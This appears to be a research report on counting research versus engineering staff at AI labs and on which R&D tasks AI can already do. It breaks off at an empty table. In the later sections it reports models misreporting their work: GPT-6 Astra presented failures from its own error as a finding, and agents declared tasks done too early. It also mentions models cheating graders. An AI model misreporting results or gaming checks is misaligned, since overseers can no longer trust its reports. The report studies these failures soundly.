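Official statistics also count many engineers as researchers. An OECD summary describes researchers as "highly trained scientists and engineers". In the United States, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Domestic R&D employees, by selected industry and R&D work activity* puts scientists, engineers and their managers in one column. Companies with one to nine employees had 28,934 researchers, 9,073 technicians and 2,829 support staff in 2023. Only 27 percent of the researchers had a PhD. These companies are far smaller than frontier labs, but they show how much a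 count can shrink if it includes only people with a PhD, the traditional qualification for a research scientist.

The OECD counts people who provide computing for a particular research project as R&D personnel, but not those in a central computer department. If a lab moved 200 infrastructure engineers from its research projects to a central team that also served customers, its official R&D headcount could fall by 200 even if the engineers kept doing much the same work.

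### The five tests for research and development

The OECD counts an activity as R&D only if it passes all five of these tests:

- Novel: it aims at findings that are new to the company and not already in use in its industry.
- Creative: it involves original ideas and goes beyond routine changes.
- Uncertain: nobody knows at the start exactly what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
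- Systematic: the company plans and budgets for it and keeps records.
- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use or repeat the results. A company can keep them secret from outsiders if it records them for its own researchers.

The novelty test is hard to apply to labs that keep their methods secret. Two labs could invent the same training method a year apart, and the second could not know that the industry already used it.

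An engineer who does routine work still counts as R&D personnel if the work directly supports a project that passes the tests for R&D. How many of a lab's engineers count therefore depends largely on whether training a new model is R&D. The OECD treats building and testing a prototype as R&D until the design works, and making copies after that as production. A new frontier model is like a prototype, since nobody knows exactly how capable it will be until training ends. A small update to an existing model, made with a settled method, is closer to production.

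### Five jobs at a lab

| Job | Is it R&D? | Likely OECD category |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a training method | Yes | Researcher |
| Writing a faster chip program for a new model | Yes, if it needs a new technique or supports an R&D project | Researcher or technician |
| Keeping a training run alive | Yes, if the run is R&D | Usually technician |
| Building a reinforcement learning environment | Yes, if it needs a new method or is part of an R&D project | Researcher or technician |
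| Maintaining a customer product | No | Not counted |

Designing a training method is clearly R&D, because the designer doesn't know whether the method will work, tests it in planned experiments and records the results. The OECD excludes routine software maintenance and the addition of features to existing programs, so maintaining a customer product clearly doesn't count. The one exception is what the OECD calls "feedback" R&D. For example, if customers complained that a model flattered them and the lab had to invent a training method to stop it, that work would count.

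Whether work on a faster chip program counts as research under the OECD's tests depends on how the engineer achieved the speedup. The OECD includes more efficient algorithms that use new techniques but excludes software built with known methods. Doubling a program's speed with a well-known memory trick would not pass on its own, but gaining 5 percent by finding a new way to arrange the arithmetic would. An outsider could not distinguish these cases by job title, or even by the size of the gain.

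Keeping a training run going is mostly troubleshooting, which the OECD normally excludes from R&D. But it counts routine debugging done before experimental development ends, so replacing a faulty server during an experimental run would be a technician's work. Some engineers do researchers' work by the OECD's definition, whatever their titles, as Meta's did when they found a way for most of a 100,000-chip cluster to keep training after a failure.

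Building reinforcement learning environments is the hardest work to classify, because the same engineer could do both routine and uncertain work in a week. The OECD doesn't count data collection as R&D unless it is an integral part of an R&D project, and writing the 500th programming task from a template is a lot like collecting data. Designing a grader for a kind of task that nobody has scored before is much more uncertain, since the model may find ways to cheat.

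### Four counts of one lab

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 300 have the title of researcher and 700 are engineers. In the past year, 210 of the researchers and 140 of the engineers were authors on papers. The researchers spend 80 percent of their time on research tasks, such as designing experiments and interpreting results, and the engineers spend 30 percent.

| Rule | Number of researchers |
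|---|---|
| People titled researcher | 300 |
| People who author papers | 350 |
| Full-time equivalents by hours spent on research | 450 |
| All technical staff | 1,000 |

Counting researchers by job title is easy, but the count can change even if the work stays the same. At xAI, it would have dropped to zero on the day Elon Musk abolished the title of researcher. Counting paper authors includes engineers who contribute to papers, but it misses people whose work the lab keeps secret, so the count can fall just because a lab publishes less. The count can also be too high, since some author lists, such as Google's for Gemini 2.5, include operations staff.

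A full-time equivalent is the number of hours people spend on R&D divided by the hours in a normal working year. Two people who each spend half their time on R&D make one full-time equivalent. The OECD prefers this measure for international comparisons and counts no one as more than one. The measure excludes anyone who spends less than a tenth of the year on R&D, or about 20 working days. If the 700 engineers each spent 5 percent of their time on R&D, they would do as much R&D as 35 full-time workers, but the count would include none of them.

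The invented lab's figure of 450 includes only time spent on researchers' tasks. The OECD's total for R&D personnel would also include time spent on technicians' tasks. To calculate either figure, a lab needs records or good estimates of how its staff spend their time.

US labs may already give the government something close to this. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics and the Census Bureau run an annual survey of companies' R&D spending and R&D employees. Companies must respond, and those known to do a lot of R&D are always in the sample. The answers are confidential, but outside researchers can apply to use the data at secure sites under rules that protect the companies' identities. The center also warns that companies differ in how they count employees in each category.

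### What visa filings add

US visa filings give a standard occupation code for some jobs titled just "member of technical staff". Before a company can employ someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, it must file an application that includes the job title and this code. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Public Disclosure File* lists both, along with the pay and the number of positions requested.

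America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists 63 filings for 2026. Of these, 23 use the code for software developers and three use the code for computer and information research scientists. The site's *H1B Visa Salaries at Anthropic, PBC* lists 50 filings, with 21 for software developers and three for research scientists. At face value, developers outnumber research scientists by seven or eight to one at both labs.

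The codes aren't a reliable guide to the work, though. In December 2025 Anthropic filed a research engineer job under the code for research scientists, according to H1B Salary Data's *Research Engineer at Anthropic, PBC $215,000*. Less than three months earlier, it had filed a job with the same title under the code for software testers, according to H1B Salary Data's *Research Engineer at Anthropic, PBC $138,445*. The code also affects the minimum pay, which was about $33,000 lower under the tester code. An employer could therefore have reasons to prefer one code when a job fits several, although both filings gave a pay range that went up to $500,000.

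OpenAI's job titles are more useful because they often include the role in brackets after "member of technical staff". *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, by the immigration company Ellis, lists the positions OpenAI requested, grouped by title. The table combines different spellings of the same role.

| Role after "member of technical staff" | Positions |
|---|---|
| Software engineer | 456 |
| Research scientist | 188 |
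| AI systems engineer | 187 |
| Data engineer | 120 |
| Research engineer | 84 |
| Research and AI systems | 75 |
| Hardware engineer | 29 |
| Data science | 17 |
| No role given | 174 |

Research scientists account for 16 percent of the 1,156 positions with a stated role. Adding research engineers raises the share to 24 percent, and adding "research and AI systems" raises it to 30 percent. If the 174 people with no stated role are included, the share could be anywhere from 14 to 39 percent, depending on what they do and which roles count as research.

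These positions are requests, not hires, and a single filing can request many of them. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC* lists exactly 62 positions each for recruiters, data science, and finance and strategy, which looks more like bulk requests than actual staffing. It also lists 223 positions with only the title "member of technical staff", so the title still does not identify the role for much of Anthropic's technical staff.

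H1B Salary Data's *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which counts filings rather than positions, lists 155 records for 2025, including 32 for software engineers and 10 for research engineers. "Research scientist" is not among its five most common titles, although it comes second in Ellis's list of positions for 2026.

Older filings are weak evidence of a shift toward engineers at OpenAI. MyVisaJobs' *Openai, Lp*, an undated page about an earlier OpenAI company, lists 42 workers under software developer codes and 19 under the research scientist code. Research scientists were 31 percent of these two groups, compared with 12 percent (three out of 26) in the 2026 filings. But the 2026 share would be 23 percent if OpenAI had used the research scientist code for three more of its developers. OpenAI also started selling products, so some of the added developers may not work on building models.

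All these figures leave out US citizens, permanent residents and staff in other countries. Anthropic's 50 filings equal about 1 percent of its staff of 5,300. The public file covers only the H-1B and two similar visas, so it also omits people on the O-1, a visa for people with extraordinary ability that well-known researchers can use. If foreign scientists are more likely than foreign engineers to qualify for an O-1, the filings would understate the share of scientists.

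### A weighted count

All four ways of counting the invented lab are versions of the same formula:

N = Σ wᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the headcount in role i, and wᵢ is the contribution to research of one person in that role, where 1 is the contribution of a full-time researcher. Multiplying each headcount by its weight and adding the results gives N, the lab's research input. Counting by hours gives people titled researcher a weight of 0.8 and engineers a weight of 0.3:

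N = 0.8 × 300 + 0.3 × 700 = 450

A count by title includes only researchers, while a count of all technical staff also includes engineers. A count of authors includes only the people who publish, who are 70% of researchers and 20% of engineers.

Pay could also serve as a weight, on the theory that a company pays people roughly what they contribute. In Ellis's list for OpenAI, the median salary was $255,000 for software engineers and $360,000 for research scientists, which would give an engineer a weight of 0.71 relative to a scientist. But these salaries exclude stock, which can be a large part of pay at AI labs. They also reflect an engineer's value to the whole company, including its products, so 0.71 probably overstates an engineer's contribution to research.

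### How the choice affects research productivity

Research productivity is progress divided by research input. Progress could mean, for example, how much less computing a lab needs each year to reach the same capability because its methods have improved.

Suppose the invented lab grows from 1,000 to 4,000 technical staff, with the number of people titled researcher rising from 300 to 600 and the number of engineers from 700 to 3,400. Suppose too that the lab still makes the same amount of progress each year and the weights don't change.

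| Rule | Input before | Input after | Growth | Fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People titled researcher | 300 | 600 | 2.0 times | 50% |
| Paper authors | 350 | 1,100 | 3.1 times | 68% |
| Hours spent on research | 450 | 1,500 | 3.3 times | 70% |
| All technical staff | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4.0 times | 75% |

The rules give different growth figures only because the mix of roles changed. A rule that always misses the same share of the research can still give the right trend. If researchers had stayed at 30 percent of technical staff, the lab would have 1,200 researchers and 2,800 engineers, and every rule would show input growing fourfold.

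When the mix of researchers and engineers changes, the share of research input that a counting rule misses changes too. If hours are the best measure of that input, counting titled researchers captured 67 percent of it before the expansion (300 out of 450) but 40 percent afterward (600 out of 1,500). The count therefore understates both the growth in research input and the fall in productivity.

The weights can also change. Anthropic says its hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgment relative to implementation, so its engineers may be doing more research. If engineers at the invented lab increased their research time from 30 to 45 percent, the count by hours would reach 2,010 after the expansion. Research input would have grown about 4.5 times, which is more than the total technical staff grew.

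A change in the survey can have a similar effect. When the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics redesigned its company survey between 2007 and 2008, the reported number of full-time equivalent scientists and engineers dropped unexpectedly. The center thinks better instructions may have caused the drop. Anyone who treated it as real would have concluded that the remaining scientists and engineers had become more productive.

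In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how easily AI labs could substitute people for computing in research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Their headcounts, from the financial data company PitchBook, did not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. They noted that this would not bias their results if the ratio between the two groups stayed constant. That is unlikely at OpenAI, which had no commercial product in 2016 and was selling ChatGPT subscriptions by 2023.

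A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In Whitfill and Wu's simpler model,

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where K is research computing, H is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. A higher σ means that labs substitute more easily between computing and people. Suppose that wages rose tenfold relative to the price of computing, while the research share of staff halved. Computing per research worker would then have grown twice as much as the headcounts suggest, and the estimate of σ would be too low by ln 2 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.3. This is small compared with their estimate of 2.58. Their alternative model, which measures computing by how many experiments at near-frontier scale it allows, gives a σ of about zero. In this case the choice of model matters much more than the mix of staff.

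The same caution applies to the public database described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), which tracks total staff at frontier labs. Dividing a lab's progress by those totals would count each new salesperson as added research input.

### Do engineers belong in the count?

The main reason to include engineers is that experiments can't happen without them. A new method for training on 100,000 chips can't be tested until someone gets it running. Leaving engineers out also gives researchers credit for the engineers' work. At the invented lab, the number of engineers per researcher rises from 2.3 to 5.7. If the extra engineers let each researcher test more ideas, counting only researchers would make them look more productive when they actually have more help.

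The reason to exclude engineers is that people can be necessary for an experiment without contributing ideas to it. Experiments also need electricity, but nobody counts the power company's staff as researchers. A lab might hire 1,000 engineers to run a larger cluster without having any more ideas to test on it. Counting those engineers in a study of whether new ideas are getting harder to find could make it look as if they are, when the lab has only bought more machines.

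This comparison goes too far for engineers who choose experiments or invent methods. A weighted count can give them partial credit, but it assumes that one role can replace another at a fixed rate. If an engineer has a weight of 0.3, ten engineers count as three researchers, even at a lab with no researchers.

A lab may instead need researchers and engineers in a fairly fixed ratio. If each researcher at the invented lab needs two engineers to test ideas, the lab had enough engineers for 350 researchers before it grew and 1,700 afterward. It had only 300 researchers before and 600 afterward, so its capacity for research only doubled.

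Now suppose each researcher needs six engineers. The lab had enough engineers to support only about 117 researchers before and 567 afterward, so its capacity grew almost fivefold, more than its total staff did. Excluding engineers from the count would be badly wrong in this case, though about right in the first. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether a lab has more ideas than it can test, which can't be determined from headcounts.

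### Which count to use

| Question | Suitable count |
|---|---|
| How many people are coming up with new methods? | Full-time equivalents on researchers' tasks |
| How does a lab's research effort compare with a country's or another industry's? | The OECD's full-time equivalents, with researchers and technicians listed separately |
| Who built a particular model? | The credits in its technical report |
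| How many people does a lab employ to do research and engineering? | All technical staff |
| Is research becoming less productive? | A weighted count with a range of weights |

Without data on hours, a count of titled researchers can give a rough answer to the first question at a lab such as Google DeepMind, which still uses separate titles, but it would be useless at xAI, where researchers and engineers share a title.

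It is best to report productivity for both low and high weights on engineers. If the weights stay fixed, productivity at the invented lab falls by 50 to 75 percent, so the direction is clear but the size of the fall is uncertain. If the lab's yearly progress had tripled, productivity would have risen by 50 percent counting only titled researchers, but fallen by 25 percent counting all technical staff. Without better data on who does the research, an outsider could not tell whether it had risen or fallen.

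## Which parts of lab work can AI already do?

AI tools now write much of the code at frontier labs, which is changing how both researchers and engineers spend their time. The two jobs overlap so much that it is more useful to ask which tasks AI can do than which job titles it threatens. Before the tools were very capable, most researchers expected AI to automate engineering before research.

### What researchers expected in 2024

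For Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. They described their work as a loop of forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and studying the result. Forming hypotheses was vital but seemed to take much less time than coding and debugging, even for senior people.

All eight researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected automation over the next five years to come mainly in engineering tasks, though they disagreed about the pace. Two thought AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, two expected only modest help, and the other four were in between. They also thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

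The researchers disagreed just as widely about how much time automation would save. One sample task was to replace part of a language model with a version that uses less compute, then train and test the result. One researcher said an AI that could do this would automate 60 percent of their time, while another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent over five years an extremely optimistic upper limit. One year later, Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of 50 percent.

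### What technical staff report

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Staff said they used Claude, the company's model, in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. They estimated their productivity gain at 50 percent, up from 20 percent.

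Debugging was the most common use, and 55 percent of staff used Claude for it every day. Forty-two percent used it daily to understand existing code, and 37 percent to add features. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They mostly kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the company. Several said this boundary kept moving as the models improved, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

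METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for speed was 3 times.

The speed figure is higher partly because people take on extra tasks that AI makes quick. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours without it. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, which makes the academic 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth little more than a week's work without AI.

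It would be useful to know whether researchers gain less from AI than engineers do. METR's sample included 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, but METR doesn't compare the two groups in its discussion of the results. Anthropic asked each person in its *Claude at Work Survey* whether their role was all research, all engineering or something in between, so it has the data for a comparison, but it published no results by role.

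Anthropic reported that its teams used Claude Code differently. Building new features made up 55 percent of the pre-training team's use, and much of this was running extra experiments.

### Why self-reports are unreliable

Anthropic's survey was not anonymous, so employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. About half of the respondents answered an open invitation on internal message channels, which probably attracted people with strong views. METR had a similar problem, since only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took part.

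METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. This may be because they remembered an experiment from early 2025, in which METR found that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

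Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI, but such experiments have become hard to run. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that more developers now refuse to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour. Others join but hold back the tasks they would least like to do unaided. Both choices remove the cases where AI probably helps most, so the experiment would underestimate AI's value.

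METR (2026) used Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate how long their tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but METR's researcher considered this a rough upper limit on the real gain, since people choose to use AI where it saves the most time.

The other method gives everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further), and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The trial was small and covered only one engineering task. It can't show the total benefit of AI because no group worked without it.

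### Writing and debugging code

Code is relatively easy to test because a program can check whether it works. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. METR also measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

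The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's estimates and found that the growth rate hardly changed. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. With an error that large, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Code can also pass its tests and still be poor. METR asked the maintainers of several software projects to review AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, according to the March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. Newer models may do better.

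One of Owen's participants said that faults are much harder to find when the program runs normally but gives the wrong results. An AI agent called Station has found at least one fault of this kind, in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) reported in a review of the contest that Station discovered the training software had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. Station shares the credit with a person, so it is unclear how much it did alone.

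### Speeding up training

The speedrun also offers a direct comparison of how well people and AI can speed up training. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed accuracy on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much labor the recent improvements had taken. Two leading contributors remembered spending about 140 hours on six changes that together improved speed by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every change in the contest. The model's estimates were too low for the six changes that METR could check, so METR scaled them all up, which gave about 16 hours per 1 percent. At $150 an hour, each 1 percent costs roughly $2,500.

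Most of this time went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent about 20 hours tinkering before any change showed promise. Once an idea worked, the coding was usually quick. Even 16 hours is probably too low, because one contributor had spent about another 500 hours over a year thinking about and discussing ideas, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records.

METR then had six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record without human help. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 GPUs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again. The two newest models did best:

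| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in speed after METR's checks | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Share of the gain the contest's maintainer would accept | About 60% | About 50% |
| Acceptable gain | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Human work needed for the acceptable gain, at 16 hours per 1% | 14 hours | 8 hours |
| Budget above which a person gives better value | $3,300 | $2,300 |

At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labor would have produced a 4 percent gain. The comparison slightly favors human labor because GPU time made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR left it out of the human figure. Two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on GPUs for all their records.

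The models' main problem was that they ran out of useful ideas, which a cheaper setup would not have solved. Opus 4.8 broke even with a person at $3,300, which corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 percent. The remaining $6,700 or so of its budget added only about 0.2 percentage points.

The break-even budgets also depend heavily on METR's estimate of human effort. The budget for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400 if people need $10,000 of labor for a 1 percent gain, and falls to $120 if they need $1,000.

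These results look worse for AI than those of Kinniment and colleagues, who found that models usually match or beat people at optimization. One reason is that Kinniment and colleagues included newer models in their tests. Another is that contestants had been improving the speedrun program for almost two years, which made further improvements unusually hard to find. METR had seen the same pattern in earlier tests, where AI agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

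### Running experiments and preparing data

AI agents can now run long series of experiments by themselves. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training program, though most were different combinations of the same few settings. However, METR had to push the agents to continue because they often declared the job finished too soon.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, had similar trouble when it ran agents on the speedrun. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped, while OpenAI's Codex kept going but could spend hours adjusting the same settings. An engineer who supervises such agents therefore writes less code but still has to notice when the search has stalled.

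Monitoring a frontier training run is a different job from managing small experiments. Ordinary software already does much of this monitoring, as it did for Llama 3. People handle the unusual faults that remain, such as a chip that produces wrong results without reporting an error. There is little public evidence on whether AI models can track down these faults.

Evidence on preparing data is also thin. Two of Owen's participants named creating or selecting data as a promising task to automate, and Meta was already using its own models to write and sort examples for Llama 3.

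The speedrun can't show whether AI is good at choosing data, because all contestants train on the same public collection of web text. GPT-5.5 rewrote the software that feeds this text to the chips, for a gain of about 0.4 percent, and the maintainer called this the "coolest" of the AI changes. But moving data faster is a systems problem that doesn't require the research judgment needed to decide which examples will make a model better.

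### Choosing experiments

AI models are weaker at deciding what to try. In its April review of the speedrun, METR rated the originality of all 77 records. Four credited an AI agent together with a person, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. Many recent human records were no deeper, so four cases are too few to show a difference. The maintainer's opinion of the July runs is stronger evidence. He described the models' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

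Prime Intellect also found that agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas. The agents needed to see new human records to keep improving.

Fairly shallow ideas can still speed up training a lot. By METR's ratings, the shallow and moderate changes made training about 21 times as fast, and the deeper ones multiplied that speed by only about 1.5, for a total speedup of about 31 times. An AI that could supply only the shallow and moderate ideas would therefore have produced most of the gain.

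However, many of the early changes borrowed techniques that other researchers had already developed, and METR did not count that work. Deep ideas can also spread beyond the speedrun. Muon, a training algorithm invented for it, has since been used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

METR has tested research judgment more directly by asking models to design new AI tests for its researchers to use. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

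Epoch AI got similar results when it tried six models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 17, 2026). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

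### Interpreting results

In an earlier round of Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but misread the results. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

One of Owen's participants had worried about nearly the same problem. If an agent tries a new design and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake. Checking the code and logs uses up some of the time the agent saved.

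GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made a simpler error in the speedrun, mistaking random variation in training time for progress. Newer models are better at avoiding this. But in Epoch AI's November test, the models still struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Will AI replace engineers first?

The results so far fit the expectation from 2024 quite well if they are sorted by task:

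| Task | Who usually does it | What AI can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Engineers and most researchers | Usually matches skilled people when a program can check the result |
| Debugging | Engineers and most researchers | Heavily used for ordinary faults; less evidence on faults that give no error |
| Speeding up training software | Research and infrastructure engineers | Finds small, real gains without help |
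| Running and watching experiments | Research engineers; infrastructure engineers on large runs | Runs many small experiments but can stop early or get stuck |
| Preparing data | Researchers and engineers | Writes and sorts examples; little evidence on choosing them |
| Choosing experiments | Research scientists and some research engineers | Mostly reuses or adjusts known ideas |
| Interpreting results | Research scientists and some research engineers | Can mistake noise or its own errors for findings |

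Automating engineering could put researchers' jobs at risk too, because they do so much of the same work, so engineers won't necessarily lose their jobs first. A hypothetical lab might have 60 research scientists who spend half their time on engineering and 40 engineers who spend all of theirs on it. If AI took over half of the engineering, it would free a quarter of each scientist's time and half of each engineer's, which equals the total time of 15 scientists and 20 engineers. Each engineer would be more likely to lose their job, but the lab could cut almost as many scientists as engineers.

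The lab might also keep all of its staff. Anthropic's employees estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, so some of the time AI saves goes into additional work.

Some engineering, like research, is hard for AI because testing an idea can be slow and expensive. Meta tested its recovery method on 98,000 GPUs only once because of the cost. A speedrun entry, by contrast, takes less than two minutes to run, although contestants need many runs to rule out luck.

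Reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade a model's attempts, so AI tends to improve faster at tasks whose results are easy to check. Finding the best settings for a learning algorithm is traditionally a researcher's task, but it is easy to grade and models already do it well. Designing the network for a new kind of cluster is engineering, but engineers may not know whether the design works until the cluster is running. How easily someone can check the result therefore seems a better guide to what AI will take over than whether the work counts as research or engineering.

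Even that distinction may not last long. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. When Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work in October, the best models met 65 percent of the requirements. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 65 percent, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the top score rose 17 points in about three weeks.

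At a score of 82 percent, a person still has to find and fix the remaining mistakes, and Hong and colleagues caution that models may be meeting the easiest requirements first. But a task can quickly stop needing a person. Epoch AI dropped simple chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

The weaknesses METR measured in July may already be smaller, especially since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated Anthropic's recent progress at about twice its earlier rate.

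### How duties and hiring have changed

In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, several engineers described themselves as managers of AI agents, and one estimated that at least 70 percent of their work had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1 to 10 percent, so staff were starting to hand over some of the work they had said they kept for themselves.

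People also did more work outside their specialty. An engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface, and researchers made their own tools for displaying data. One employee who did not know Linux well had Claude solve most of their infrastructure problems. If many researchers do the same, infrastructure engineers will get fewer routine requests and spend more time on difficult ones.

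Some staff worried about who would be able to check the AI's work in future, since reviewing code takes skills that people usually learn by writing it and fixing their own mistakes. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which someone with less experience might have accepted. Senior engineers also said that junior colleagues came to them less often, because Claude could answer most of their questions.

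Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring has shifted toward senior people and judgment, as one would expect if AI were taking over the well-specified coding that beginners used to do. But a company growing as fast as Anthropic might prefer experienced people anyway because it has too few managers to train beginners.

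## How much faster would AI progress be if the engineering were automated?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a first estimate of what a lab would gain if AI took over its coding, debugging and running of experiments. It covers any job in which only one part gets faster. If that part takes up a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

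times as fast. The rest of the job takes as long as before (1 − f), while the faster part shrinks to f/s.

Suppose engineering takes up 70 percent of a lab's working time, as in the earlier example of 60 research scientists and 40 engineers. If AI makes engineering 10 times as fast, work that used to take 100 days takes 37 (30 for everything else and 7 for engineering), so the lab is 2.7 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the other 30 days would remain, so the lab would be only 3.3 times as fast.

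| Engineering's share of the work | Gain if engineering is 10 times as fast | Gain if engineering takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

A tenfold speedup is a lot to assume. In METR's trial, people with a newer Claude model did one engineering task 1.8 times as fast as people with an older model. The same gain across all engineering would make this lab about 1.45 times as fast.

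### Why the real gain could be lower or higher

Amdahl's law applies to a whole lab only if people can move freely from engineering to other work. Suppose the 40 engineers in the example can't do the scientists' research. The 60 scientists, who used to spend half their time on engineering, can at most double their research by giving up engineering entirely. The lab then becomes 2 times as fast instead of 2.7, and it needs only 14 of the engineers to keep up.

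*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that automation could also shift people toward checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. If this checking added 10 days, the 100-day job would take 47 days instead of 37, and the speedup would fall to 2.1 times.

On the other hand, faster engineering changes which experiments are worth running. Suppose an experiment has a 20 percent chance of success if a researcher spends three days choosing it, and a 10 percent chance if the researcher spends half a day. Either way, the engineering takes seven days without AI and 0.7 days with it.

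| How the researcher chooses | Days per success without AI | Days per success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully (3 days, 20% chance) | 50 | 18.5 |
| Quickly (half a day, 10% chance) | 75 | 12 |

With AI, the better strategy changes from choosing experiments carefully to choosing them quickly and running more. The time per success falls from 50 days to 12, so the researcher is 4.2 times as fast. This exceeds the limit of 3.3 given by Amdahl's law, which assumes that the job doesn't change.

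The share of work that AI can do also grows as the models improve. In the economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology both increases the research that each unit of computing can do and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share fell from 30 percent to 10 percent, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 3.3 times to 10 times.

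But running more experiments takes more computing power. The researcher in the example goes from one experiment every 10 days to one every 1.2 days, which takes about eight times as much computing power if the experiments stay the same size.

### Adding computing power

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. A common choice for AI research is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

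where F is research output, K is computing for research, L is labor and γ is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1, a lab with plenty of labor can make up for a shortage of computing quite well. Below 1, extra labor soon stops helping unless computing grows too. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

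The table gives labor and computing equal weight and holds computing fixed. It compares two increases in labor. The first is 2.7-fold, the result from Amdahl's law when only engineering becomes ten times faster. The second is tenfold, which assumes that AI speeds up research judgment as much as engineering.

| Elasticity | Research output with 2.7 times the labor | Research output with 10 times the labor |
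|---|---|---|
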